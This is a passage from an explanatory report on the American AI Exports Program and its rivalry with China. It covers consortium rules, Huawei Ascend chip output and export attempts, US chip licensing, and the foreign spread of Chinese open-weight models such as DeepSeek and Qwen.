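# The American AI Exports Program and the competition with China's AI technology stack

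## How the American AI Exports Program works and why it is aimed at China

The American AI Exports Program is a United States government effort to promote sales of American artificial intelligence (AI) abroad. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, models, software and services, and the government helps them reach foreign buyers. President Donald Trump created the program by executive order on July 23, 2025, and the Department of Commerce runs it. By November 2026 Commerce was calling it the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's new official term for AI in general, and does not imply superhuman ability.

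The program's main purpose is to get other countries to build on American rather than Chinese technology. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), sets out to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", though it never names China. The Commerce Department's later rules exclude companies from any "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. They also favor proposals for markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from such a country.

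### The layers of the stack

The "AI stack" is the set of layers needed to run AI. The order lists five, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page describes them roughly as follows:

1. Hardware: data centers and their cooling, chips, servers, storage and networking. The order also puts cloud services here, meaning computing that customers rent over the internet.
2. Data pipelines and labeling systems: the tools that collect, clean and prepare data for a model.
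3. AI models, from large general ones to specialized ones.
4. Security for the models, the data and the machines underneath.
5. Applications, the finished products that put AI to work in a hospital, a farm or a tax office.

A full-stack package is an offer that covers all five layers, and a consortium is the group of companies behind it. Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and uses its Informatica software to handle the data. The AI agents run on models from Salesforce or other companies. Such a package is closer to a software subscription than to a new data center.

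### From executive order to 33 consortia

The White House's AI Action Plan, released the same day as the order, also contained the idea, but most people overlooked it, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). The order gave Commerce 90 days to set the program up. In late October 2025, Commerce published a request for information in the Federal Register with 28 questions, including which countries to favor, whether to let in another country's "national champion", and what the government would gain or lose by picking more consortia rather than fewer. Commerce received 238 comments.

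Commerce announced the call for proposals on March 16, 2026, later than planned, and accepted applications from April 1 to June 30. In July it reported receiving 78. It had promised to check applications for completeness within about two weeks and decide within 60 days after that, so even last-minute applicants could expect an answer in September. Commerce named the first 33 packages on November 16. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted only 19 companies leading them, because several lead more than one. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are among the 19.

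Commerce calls these 33 pre-set consortia. They are standing teams whose packages go on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. A pre-set consortium can apply without a buyer. Commerce also set November 30 as the opening date for a second route, for "on-demand" consortia that form around a single deal and supply only the layers it requires.

### Who can take part

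The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the program, set out the eligibility rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each consortium needs an "anchor member", an American company without a foreign parent, which submits the proposal and is responsible for it. In every layer, the company that supplies the most by value must be a member. Beyond that, the rules differ by layer.

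American content should generally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. A package that falls short can still be accepted, and meeting the threshold does not guarantee acceptance. This flexibility is probably deliberate, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

Models must meet a stricter test: their owner must be at least 51 percent American-owned and American-controlled, with no controlling stake from a country of concern. The call relaxes the requirement for American ownership and control for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it. Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, are excluded even if an American company supports them. The call does not address models that an American company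 has built from a Chinese one.

No consortium may include a member, subcontractor or local partner that is based in a country of concern or majority-owned by entities there. The rule for hardware components from such companies is slightly less strict and requires applicants to disclose them.

Companies from friendly countries can join, but they normally cannot be the main hardware supplier or supply the model. The exception, for "National Champion Enterprises", applies only in the champion's home country. A French developer could thus supply the model in a package for France but could not use the exception to supply one for Brazil. Several think tanks had wanted a larger role for allies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* that Washington should work with allies across the entire stack. The Center for a New American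 Security, in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), proposed letting selected treaty allies and their companies take part on a reciprocal basis.

### What a designated package gets

A package that Commerce selects, or "designates", may receive some or all of the following:

- introductions to foreign officials and advocacy for particular deals
- a place at program events
- priority review of its applications for export licenses, which American law requires before a company can send listed technology such as advanced chips to many countries
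- priority referral to federal agencies that finance exports

Designation is not a contract or a grant. Under the call's explicit terms, it does not guarantee a license, financing, any particular advocacy or a buyer. Commerce also keeps the right to help a rival consortium or a company outside the program.

The financing referrals go to existing agencies, which apply their own lending standards and have other work to do. The order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies as the available tools. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the two main agencies, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, have about $305 billion in combined authority over six years, for every kind of project. Spread evenly, that is about $51 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $650 billion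 that the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. Most of the public money will probably go to things like power plants and mines. The Export-Import Bank has signaled that it may put all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals.

The program therefore cannot buy market share. At best it can remove a few obstacles, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the strategic argument.

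### The strategic case

CNAS and IFP both filed comments with Commerce in December 2025, and both broadly support the program. The case for it rests on five premises:

1. Countries are choosing their AI suppliers now.
2. The choice is hard to reverse.
3. A country that chooses China exposes itself, and the United States, to espionage, influence and coercion.
4. Foreign sales pay for American companies' research and growth.
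5. Government help changes which supplier a country picks.

These are separate claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

CNAS describes a "narrow window" in which countries are making foundational choices. IFP's figures partly support this, since only 33 countries hosted any public cloud computing for AI by mid-2025, so most of the world had yet to commit itself. But IFP also finds that many governments have no clear idea what they want AI for. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in May 2024, and construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because there were too few customers. A country with so little demand is not about to lock itself in to any supplier, so the window, if there is one, closes at different times in different countries.

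How easily a country can reverse its choice depends on what it buys. IFP thinks cloud services bind a customer more tightly than chips do, because a cloud customer keeps paying for computing, platform and applications together, whereas a buyer of American chips can run Chinese software on them. Cloud lock-in has proved temporary in at least one case. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, Just Security, 2026) describes how France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud and, after years of argument, moved to a French supplier. CNAS seems to want customers to be both locked in and free to switch. It hopes the program will "lock in an enduring advantage" for American and allied exporters, but it also recommends interoperable standards so that customers can avoid dependence on any one vendor. These aims are compatible only if customers switch among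 American and allied suppliers and never to a Chinese one.

The security premise is that a company operating a country's data centers or maintaining its software may be able to read data, alter results or cut off service, and that Beijing could press a Chinese company to do so. But any foreign supplier poses the same kind of risk. IFP says one advantage of American-run cloud services is that the provider can identify its customers and revoke their access. The French dispute was about the possibility that Washington could get at the data. Demands for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to develop, deploy and govern AI on its own terms, come from the same worry about foreign suppliers.

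CNAS notes that companies like Google and Microsoft earn roughly half their revenue abroad, and that start-ups shut out of foreign markets would struggle to grow. One could argue from this that exports fund research. But this economic rationale favors different countries from the security one. To protect revenue, the program should defend sales in Germany and Japan, whereas to keep Chinese systems out of places that might otherwise adopt them, it should focus on Indonesia or Nigeria, where much less revenue is at stake.

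### The 5G precedent

Much of the urgency comes from an earlier contest over mobile networks. In the 2010s Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, sold networks around the world at low prices, often with loans from Chinese state banks. By the time Washington began pressing other governments to keep Huawei out of their fifth-generation (5G) networks, many already depended on its equipment. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and gave its operators until 2027 to finish. A Just Security article warns of "a version of the 5G story" in AI, with Chinese infrastructure embedded in supply chains across the developing world.

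The comparison with 5G holds for how dependence builds up and for the role of state finance, but the starting positions differ. The United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment and had to recommend Swedish, Finnish or South Korean ones, whereas its AI companies are ahead. IFP reports that in 2025 they accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centers outside the United States, and China still makes too few AI chips to meet its own demand. The precedent is most useful for poorer markets, where a Chinese supplier can bundle a modest number of chips with networks, other infrastructure and state backing, and where American companies have had less reason to do business.

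### Control, diffusion and leverage

In 2024 Winter-Levy distinguished three strategies for American AI policy abroad: control, which keeps the technology away from rivals; diffusion, which spreads it so that others come to rely on it; and leverage, which uses access to it as a bargaining chip. The program appears to be a diffusion strategy, but it also depends on control and leverage.

CNAS argues that American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment are one reason China has so few AI chips to export. It also argues that large sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 would weaken the program, because they would free Chinese companies to sell more of their own chips abroad.

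Export controls can also get in the way of export promotion. Commerce announced new limits on chip exports on the same day it named the 33 consortia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because of the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. Brazil and Indonesia are clear examples of swing markets, countries that could plausibly build on either American or Chinese AI. IFP had warned a year earlier that a sudden change in controls could delay deployments, and had asked the government to plan promotion and restriction together.

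The rule exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent from the new license requirement, if the companies meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian cloud company now has to apply for a license to get its chips, while Microsoft can bring its own to Indonesia without a new one. This favors American-run cloud services in those markets, the option IFP prefers for countries that are not close allies. The license requirement also makes priority review more valuable and gives Washington something to withhold. A government that wants to own its computing may well see this as leverage.

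### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil accept the program's strategic logic but criticize its design. In June 2026, with the first applications almost due, they wrote that the program risked "mostly claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway". They propose judging it by additionality, or whether federal support changes what happens. They point out that the first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American suppliers.

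The November list does little to settle the doubt. Microsoft and IBM are already well known to foreign customers, and Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. These companies may still need help to win a contested deal in a country such as Egypt, but because they are already established abroad, their future sales will be weak evidence of what the program achieved.

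Commerce's selection process makes the problem worse. Its call names no priority countries. Proposals are selected through a "national interest determination" that has no scoring formula and can weigh each consideration differently from one proposal to the next. Just Security notes that the call never defines the national interest and covers its four criteria in fewer than 70 words. Some discretion makes sense, since packages for Brazil and Poland raise different questions, but companies cannot tell which markets the government cares about, and outsiders have no stated aim to measure the results against. Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt spoke of exporting AI "to allies around the world" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), but the help is least likely to matter in allied countries.

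CNAS and IFP answered this objection before anyone raised it against the finished rules. Private companies underinvest in some strategically important countries because returns are slow or political risk is high, and a little public support can be enough to change their decision. Insurance against expropriation or a currency collapse can bring in private lenders, and an ambassador can sometimes get a meeting at a ministry when a sales team cannot. IFP would spend the program's resources on places like Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and none of its scarce financing on Europe or the Gulf, where American companies are already strong or expanding fast. It also cites the US Trade and Development Agency, whose audited figures attribute $231 of American exports to each dollar it spent in 2024. That figure has the same weakness as the program, since the exports are a gain only if they would not have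 happened otherwise.

This is a good defense of a program that concentrates on swing markets, but Commerce has not clearly built one. Commerce says in its call for proposals that they will "generally present a stronger national interest case" where demand exists and American engagement can sway a buyer's decision. That is close to an additionality test, but the call also allows Commerce to designate a package for any foreign market. The on-demand route may be better at finding deals that need help, because each application concerns an actual deal and Commerce can ask what is blocking it. It could also be worse, since a deal far enough along for an application may be one that would have closed anyway.

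Winter-Levy and Tawil concede that the deals that most need government help are also the most likely to become projects with no lasting business behind them. Kenya's unbuilt data center had the backing of both governments. IFP proposes judging the program by how soon data centers start running, how fully customers use them and whether they renew their contracts. So far, the government has tended to announce totals. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited the department's advocacy with $383 billion in deals across all industries since January 2025. A month later the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) put the chips that Qatar may now import at tens of billions of dollars. Qatar is a rich state in the Gulf, the region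 where IFP thought American companies least needed help.

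## Chips: Huawei Ascend and China's capacity to export

The case for the program assumes that China has AI hardware to sell. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Huawei began offering them abroad in 2025, but by late August 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed sale. Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but the bigger obstacle to exports is that Huawei cannot make enough of them even for China.

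### What Huawei sells

Huawei's AI chips in 2026 range from the older Ascend 910B and 910C to the new 950 family. American and allied export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, therefore uses an older process than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Each Ascend chip is weaker as a result, and Huawei compensates by joining many of them into one machine.

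An ordinary AI server holds eight chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, and a cluster due in 2027 will link 4,096 of the next generation, the Ascend 960. Fast connections let all the chips share memory, so software can treat the cluster as a single computer and the chips spend less time waiting for data. Huawei said in a keynote that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in a 100,000-chip system built from ordinary servers (财经网, *华为全联接大会2026启幕*, 2026). A Huawei executive claims that the new design lets a system of that size use 35 percent of its theoretical computing power, up from 20 percent (李, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, 2026).

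Huawei also has to replace CUDA, the Nvidia software platform most AI developers write their code for. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which it has made open source. In September 2026 Huawei reported about 5,200 monthly active developers in the CANN community and said that outsiders outnumbered its own staff for the first time. That is progress, but the community is still small for a company that wants Ascend to run every AI model in the world.

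Customers who do not want to build a data center can buy "AI in a box" bundles, which are servers that come with chips, software and usually a Chinese model already installed. A ministry or hospital can run one on its own premises. Because a bundle needs few chips, it is probably the easiest Ascend product to export.

### Performance per chip

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper by Chris McGuire, is the most detailed public comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. McGuire is a former State Department and National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He used the companies' published roadmaps to compare the processing power of their best chips. Nvidia's was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027.

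McGuire thinks Huawei's specifications overstate its chips' performance. The 910C has about 80 percent of the rated processing power of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. But researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C performed only about 60 percent as well as the H100, a close relative of the H200. Huawei's roadmap also rated the 950 chips, planned for 2026, below the 910C. McGuire read this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most of the processors inside the 910C. In an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he mentioned a more benign possibility, that the 950 might contain only one processor, while the 910C packages two together.

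Some of this is now out of date. In September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT, the first chip of its next generation, forward by three quarters to early 2027. It is rated at 2 petaflops (two million billion calculations a second) at 8-bit precision, about the same as the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. McGuire's 17-fold ratio appears to compare Nvidia's 2027 chip with the 910C. Replacing the 910C with the 960DT would lower the ratio to about 14. Huawei's newer chips also support 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which McGuire criticized the older ones for lacking. If Huawei keeps to its new date, its lag behind Nvidia will have shrunk from nearly four years to about three.

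### Total output

A customer can make up for weak chips by buying more of them, so McGuire also multiplied each company's performance per chip by the number of chips it makes. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips, the Commerce Department's figure, to 400,000. McGuire started his middle scenario at 400,000 and doubled all of its figures for an aggressive scenario.

| McGuire's assumptions and result | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
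|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would remain below half of Nvidia's total. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate of 1 to 2 percent.

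High-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei's output more than the supply of processors does. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked the memory to go with them. Huawei has also been drawing on a stockpile of nearly 3 million Ascend dies, which TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 for what turned out to be a Huawei proxy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that these dies had the combined computing power of about a million H100s. Huawei cannot repeat that purchase, so part of the growth in SMIC's production will only replace the dies that TSMC supplied.

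The best evidence that McGuire was too pessimistic about Huawei comes from 2026. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's expected 2026 chip revenue at about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion. Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, the high-memory version of the 950, in Inner Mongolia. The 950 chips are the first Ascends to use memory designed by Huawei, The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Huawei can make that memory in volume, the worst bottleneck will ease, but the company has released few details about production.

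None of this amounts to millions of chips, though. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 clusters of the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, that is about 400,000 chips, not counting those in ordinary servers. The flagship cluster of 950s was supposed to hold 8,192 chips, but the machine Huawei showed in July 2026 held 1,024, according to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (董, 2026). Overtaking Nvidia in China is also easier when the US and Chinese governments both restrict Nvidia's sales there.

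The clearest sign of a shortage is Huawei's recent 60 percent increase in the price of the 950DT, which it blamed on tight component supply. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company has also admitted it cannot keep up with demand.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argues that total computing power matters less than whether China can concentrate enough of its accelerators in one place. That is reasonable if the contest is to train the best model, but chips concentrated in a region such as Inner Mongolia are not available for export to buyers in cities such as Cairo.

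In March 2025 Gregory Allen argued in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that American strategy depended on preventing large-scale chip smuggling and on keeping Huawei and SMIC from becoming a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He expected export controls to slow China at best. Since then Washington has approved sales of chips it used to block. Huawei has become a viable alternative inside China for running models, though developers such as DeepSeek still train them largely on Nvidia chips.

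### Ascend sales abroad

Huawei's known attempts to sell Ascend chips abroad are few and small:

- **Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025:** Huawei offered a couple of thousand chips, and only its second-best model, because it was making too few 910Cs. No deal followed.
- **Latin America, June 2026:** The head of Huawei's regional cloud business said the company was considering Ascend deployments there, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
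- **Egypt, August 2026:** Huawei bid to supply the government with 2,008 chips within 12 months, at least 1,408 of them from the 950 series.
- **Malaysia, September 2026:** The government was considering the 910C for a $494 million national AI project. It had not chosen a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear, according to Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*.

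These are all offers or plans, and no report confirms a delivery under any of them. In 2025, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider spoke of Huawei having 100 chips in Malaysia, which would be a trivial number.

Huawei's bid in Egypt shows that even a small export order can draw a US response. The whole order would equal a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The State Department still tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A completed sale would show that foreign demand exists and that Huawei can deliver.

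### American chips for China

Whether Huawei can spare chips for export depends partly on how many American chips reach China. The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million. Tencent and ByteDance could each buy 150,000 chips, counting subsidiaries, and Alibaba could buy 75,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records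 do not cover approvals after May.

Far fewer chips arrived. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the previous quarter it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China, or just under 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

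### How many chips China can spare

The number of chips China can export without deepening its own shortage is a matter of subtraction:

exportable chips = Huawei's output − (Chinese demand − imports)

Nobody has a good figure for Chinese demand. The 3.4 million chips in the license applications are a rough stand-in. That is too high if companies padded their applications, and too low because it leaves out buyers who never applied. Since an Ascend does roughly 60 percent of the work of an H200, a million Ascends count as 600,000 H200s. Using McGuire's two output scenarios for 2026, the surplus or shortfall in H200 equivalents comes to:

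| H200-class chips imported | Huawei makes 1 million Ascends | Huawei makes 2 million Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.8 million | −2.2 million |
| 880,000 (every approved chip) | −1.9 million | −1.3 million |
| 3 million (McGuire's import scenario) | +0.2 million | +0.8 million |

Selling Nvidia chips to China would free Huawei's for export, as CNAS and McGuire argue, but on these numbers only if the sales were very large. Until imports reach somewhere between 2.2 and 2.8 million H200s, each additional one reduces the Chinese shortage without creating a surplus, and deliveries so far are far below that. Chinese demand would probably also grow as supply improved, and H200s used for training do not free an equal number of Ascends, which mostly run finished models.

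However, the calculation is seriously incomplete because Beijing can choose to export during a shortage. The Egyptian order is 0.2 percent of a million chips, and the Chinese government could support dozens of deals that size if it thought the diplomatic gain was worth it. Keeping Nvidia chips out of China can therefore stop Huawei from supplying the world at scale, but not from supplying a few showcase projects.

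Chinese companies may also have a way to compete abroad without Ascend chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the American chips licensed to each company must stay outside the mainland. A Chinese cloud company could in principle put these chips in a foreign data center and sell computing to local customers. McGuire warned of this in December 2025, when he found no evidence of any large Chinese-owned and operated AI data center abroad.

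### The case for selling to China

Nvidia and its supporters draw the opposite conclusion about sales to China. They argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei will lose the revenue and users it needs to improve. In their view, cutting those developers off forces them to make Ascend work, and a working Ascend is ready for export.

The growth of CANN and of Huawei's chip revenue fits this argument. So does DeepSeek's continued reliance on Nvidia for training, which suggests that developers stay with CUDA when they can. But demand for Huawei's chips exceeds its supply, so Nvidia's sales would probably take little revenue from it for now. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument, and McGuire thinks the policy of matching China's best chips has encouraged American companies to exaggerate how good those chips are.

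Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports weaken both camps' arguments. If Beijing is trying to reduce dependence on the United States, Washington cannot keep Chinese developers dependent simply by offering to sell. The restrictions also count against McGuire, who thought China's refusal of an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better ones. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing still held back most of the chips. Beijing may again be bargaining for something better, but it now seems at least as likely that it actually prefers Chinese chips.

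### Promotion against control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, which requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, also restricts remote access. Before the rule, a Chinese company could rent American chips in a foreign data center even when it could not buy them. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such computing have 90 days to obtain a license. The requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

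Rented computing has the same effect as imported chips in the supply calculation, because it meets Chinese demand that would otherwise fall on Huawei. If the restriction works, Chinese companies will want more Ascends and Huawei will have fewer to sell abroad, which will help the United States promote its own AI exports.

The five-country license is harder to reconcile with the program. It has a sound rationale, since Nvidia chips smuggled from Malaysia to China also relieve the Chinese shortage. But the Straits Times describes the smuggling of Nvidia's best chips as modest, and the license burdens swing markets. A Malaysian company that wants Nvidia chips for the national AI project now needs Washington's permission, while Huawei can ship without it. Trump officials have warned Malaysia against using Huawei chips, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite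 US Warning* (2026). The exemption for companies with American headquarters does little for a project meant to keep national data under domestic control.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and which would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, and the Commerce Department had already announced in May 2025 that it would be withdrawn. The repeal changes nothing in practice for most countries, but the five on the new list face a license requirement. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

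A week after announcing the rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce offered Qatar much better terms. It agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 200,000 reserved for data centers that American companies operate and 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. Qatar accepted security requirements, including controls on remote access and checks on customers. McGuire calculated that, even on generous assumptions, 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips equaled half of Huawei's entire Chinese output in 2025. If QAI receives chips of that class, its share alone will exceed Huawei's output for that year. American suppliers can evidently offer volumes that Huawei cannot, but in Malaysia, where Huawei is a serious contender, a local company must apply for a license and wait for a decision.

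## Open-weight models: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi abroad

China can spread its AI models abroad even if it has no chips to spare for export. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on whatever hardware they have, with no shipment or continuing contract and usually no payment. A ministry in Brazil, for example, can adopt a Chinese model without Huawei supplying any Ascend chips.

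Chinese open-weight models drew Washington's attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R Street's *Model Panic* calls the release "a strategic shock". R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

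Some of the shock at R1 came from people having overlooked DeepSeek's earlier progress. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* averages four benchmarks and scores DeepSeek's previous model, V3, at 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The famous training cost of about $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, excluding research and hardware. Still, R1 showed that chip controls had not kept a Chinese company far from the frontier, and that the company was willing to give its model away.

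### Capability and price

Four Chinese families now lead among open-weight models: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Kimi from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and GLM from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 among the most capable. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. AKE's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released stronger models.

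The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin, so a buyer who requires an American model with downloadable weights has fewer good ones to choose from.

Epoch AI's figure may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber skills. Any of these lags would matter a great deal to an intelligence agency but would hardly affect an office that summarizes planning applications.

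Price is the stronger attraction for most buyers. R Street says GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Such comparisons depend heavily on the American model chosen. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance.

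A model that is free to download still costs money to run. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, and an ordinary server has eight. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters fits on a single H200. Governments with modest budgets will mostly use the small models, which come closer to being free to run.

### Who uses Chinese models

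Nobody knows how many people use Chinese open-weight models, because downloaded models send no usage data to their developers. Each available measure covers a different part of the market, and the most detailed figures date from 2025, before the release of Kimi K3.

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. But downloads are an imprecise measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a company can serve a million customers from one copy. The number of models adapted from existing ones is a better indicator. In September 2025, 63 percent of new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, though many of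 those are hobby projects.

Paid usage looks different. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers handle about 88 percent of American companies' production use of AI through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. That figure excludes models that companies run themselves. The article's author also works for Reflection, a company with an interest in open weights. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent of weekly traffic in the year to November 2025 and approached 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and large companies tend to buy directly.

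The best country-level data come from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market in January 2026 at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. American companies restrict or withhold their services in those countries, so export promotion could not have changed much there. Africa is more relevant to the program. Microsoft estimated that people there used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. These estimates cover only DeepSeek's own service and don't measure who has downloaded Qwen.

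Some governments have also built on Chinese weights. In June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen, two days after Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the day before Rio's release. According to Lawfare, the timing was no coincidence. Two days is too short to train these models, so the American decision could at most have influenced when they were released and how they were advertised.

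### A ministry runs Qwen

Suppose a health ministry in a swing market wants a system to answer citizens' questions. Its engineers download Qwen and run it on Nvidia chips rented from an American cloud company. The first column below describes that arrangement, and the other two show how it changes if the ministry uses a hosted service instead.

| | Qwen in an American cloud | Qwen through Alibaba's service | Closed American model through its developer |
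|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns money | The cloud company and Nvidia | Alibaba | The developer and its cloud supplier |
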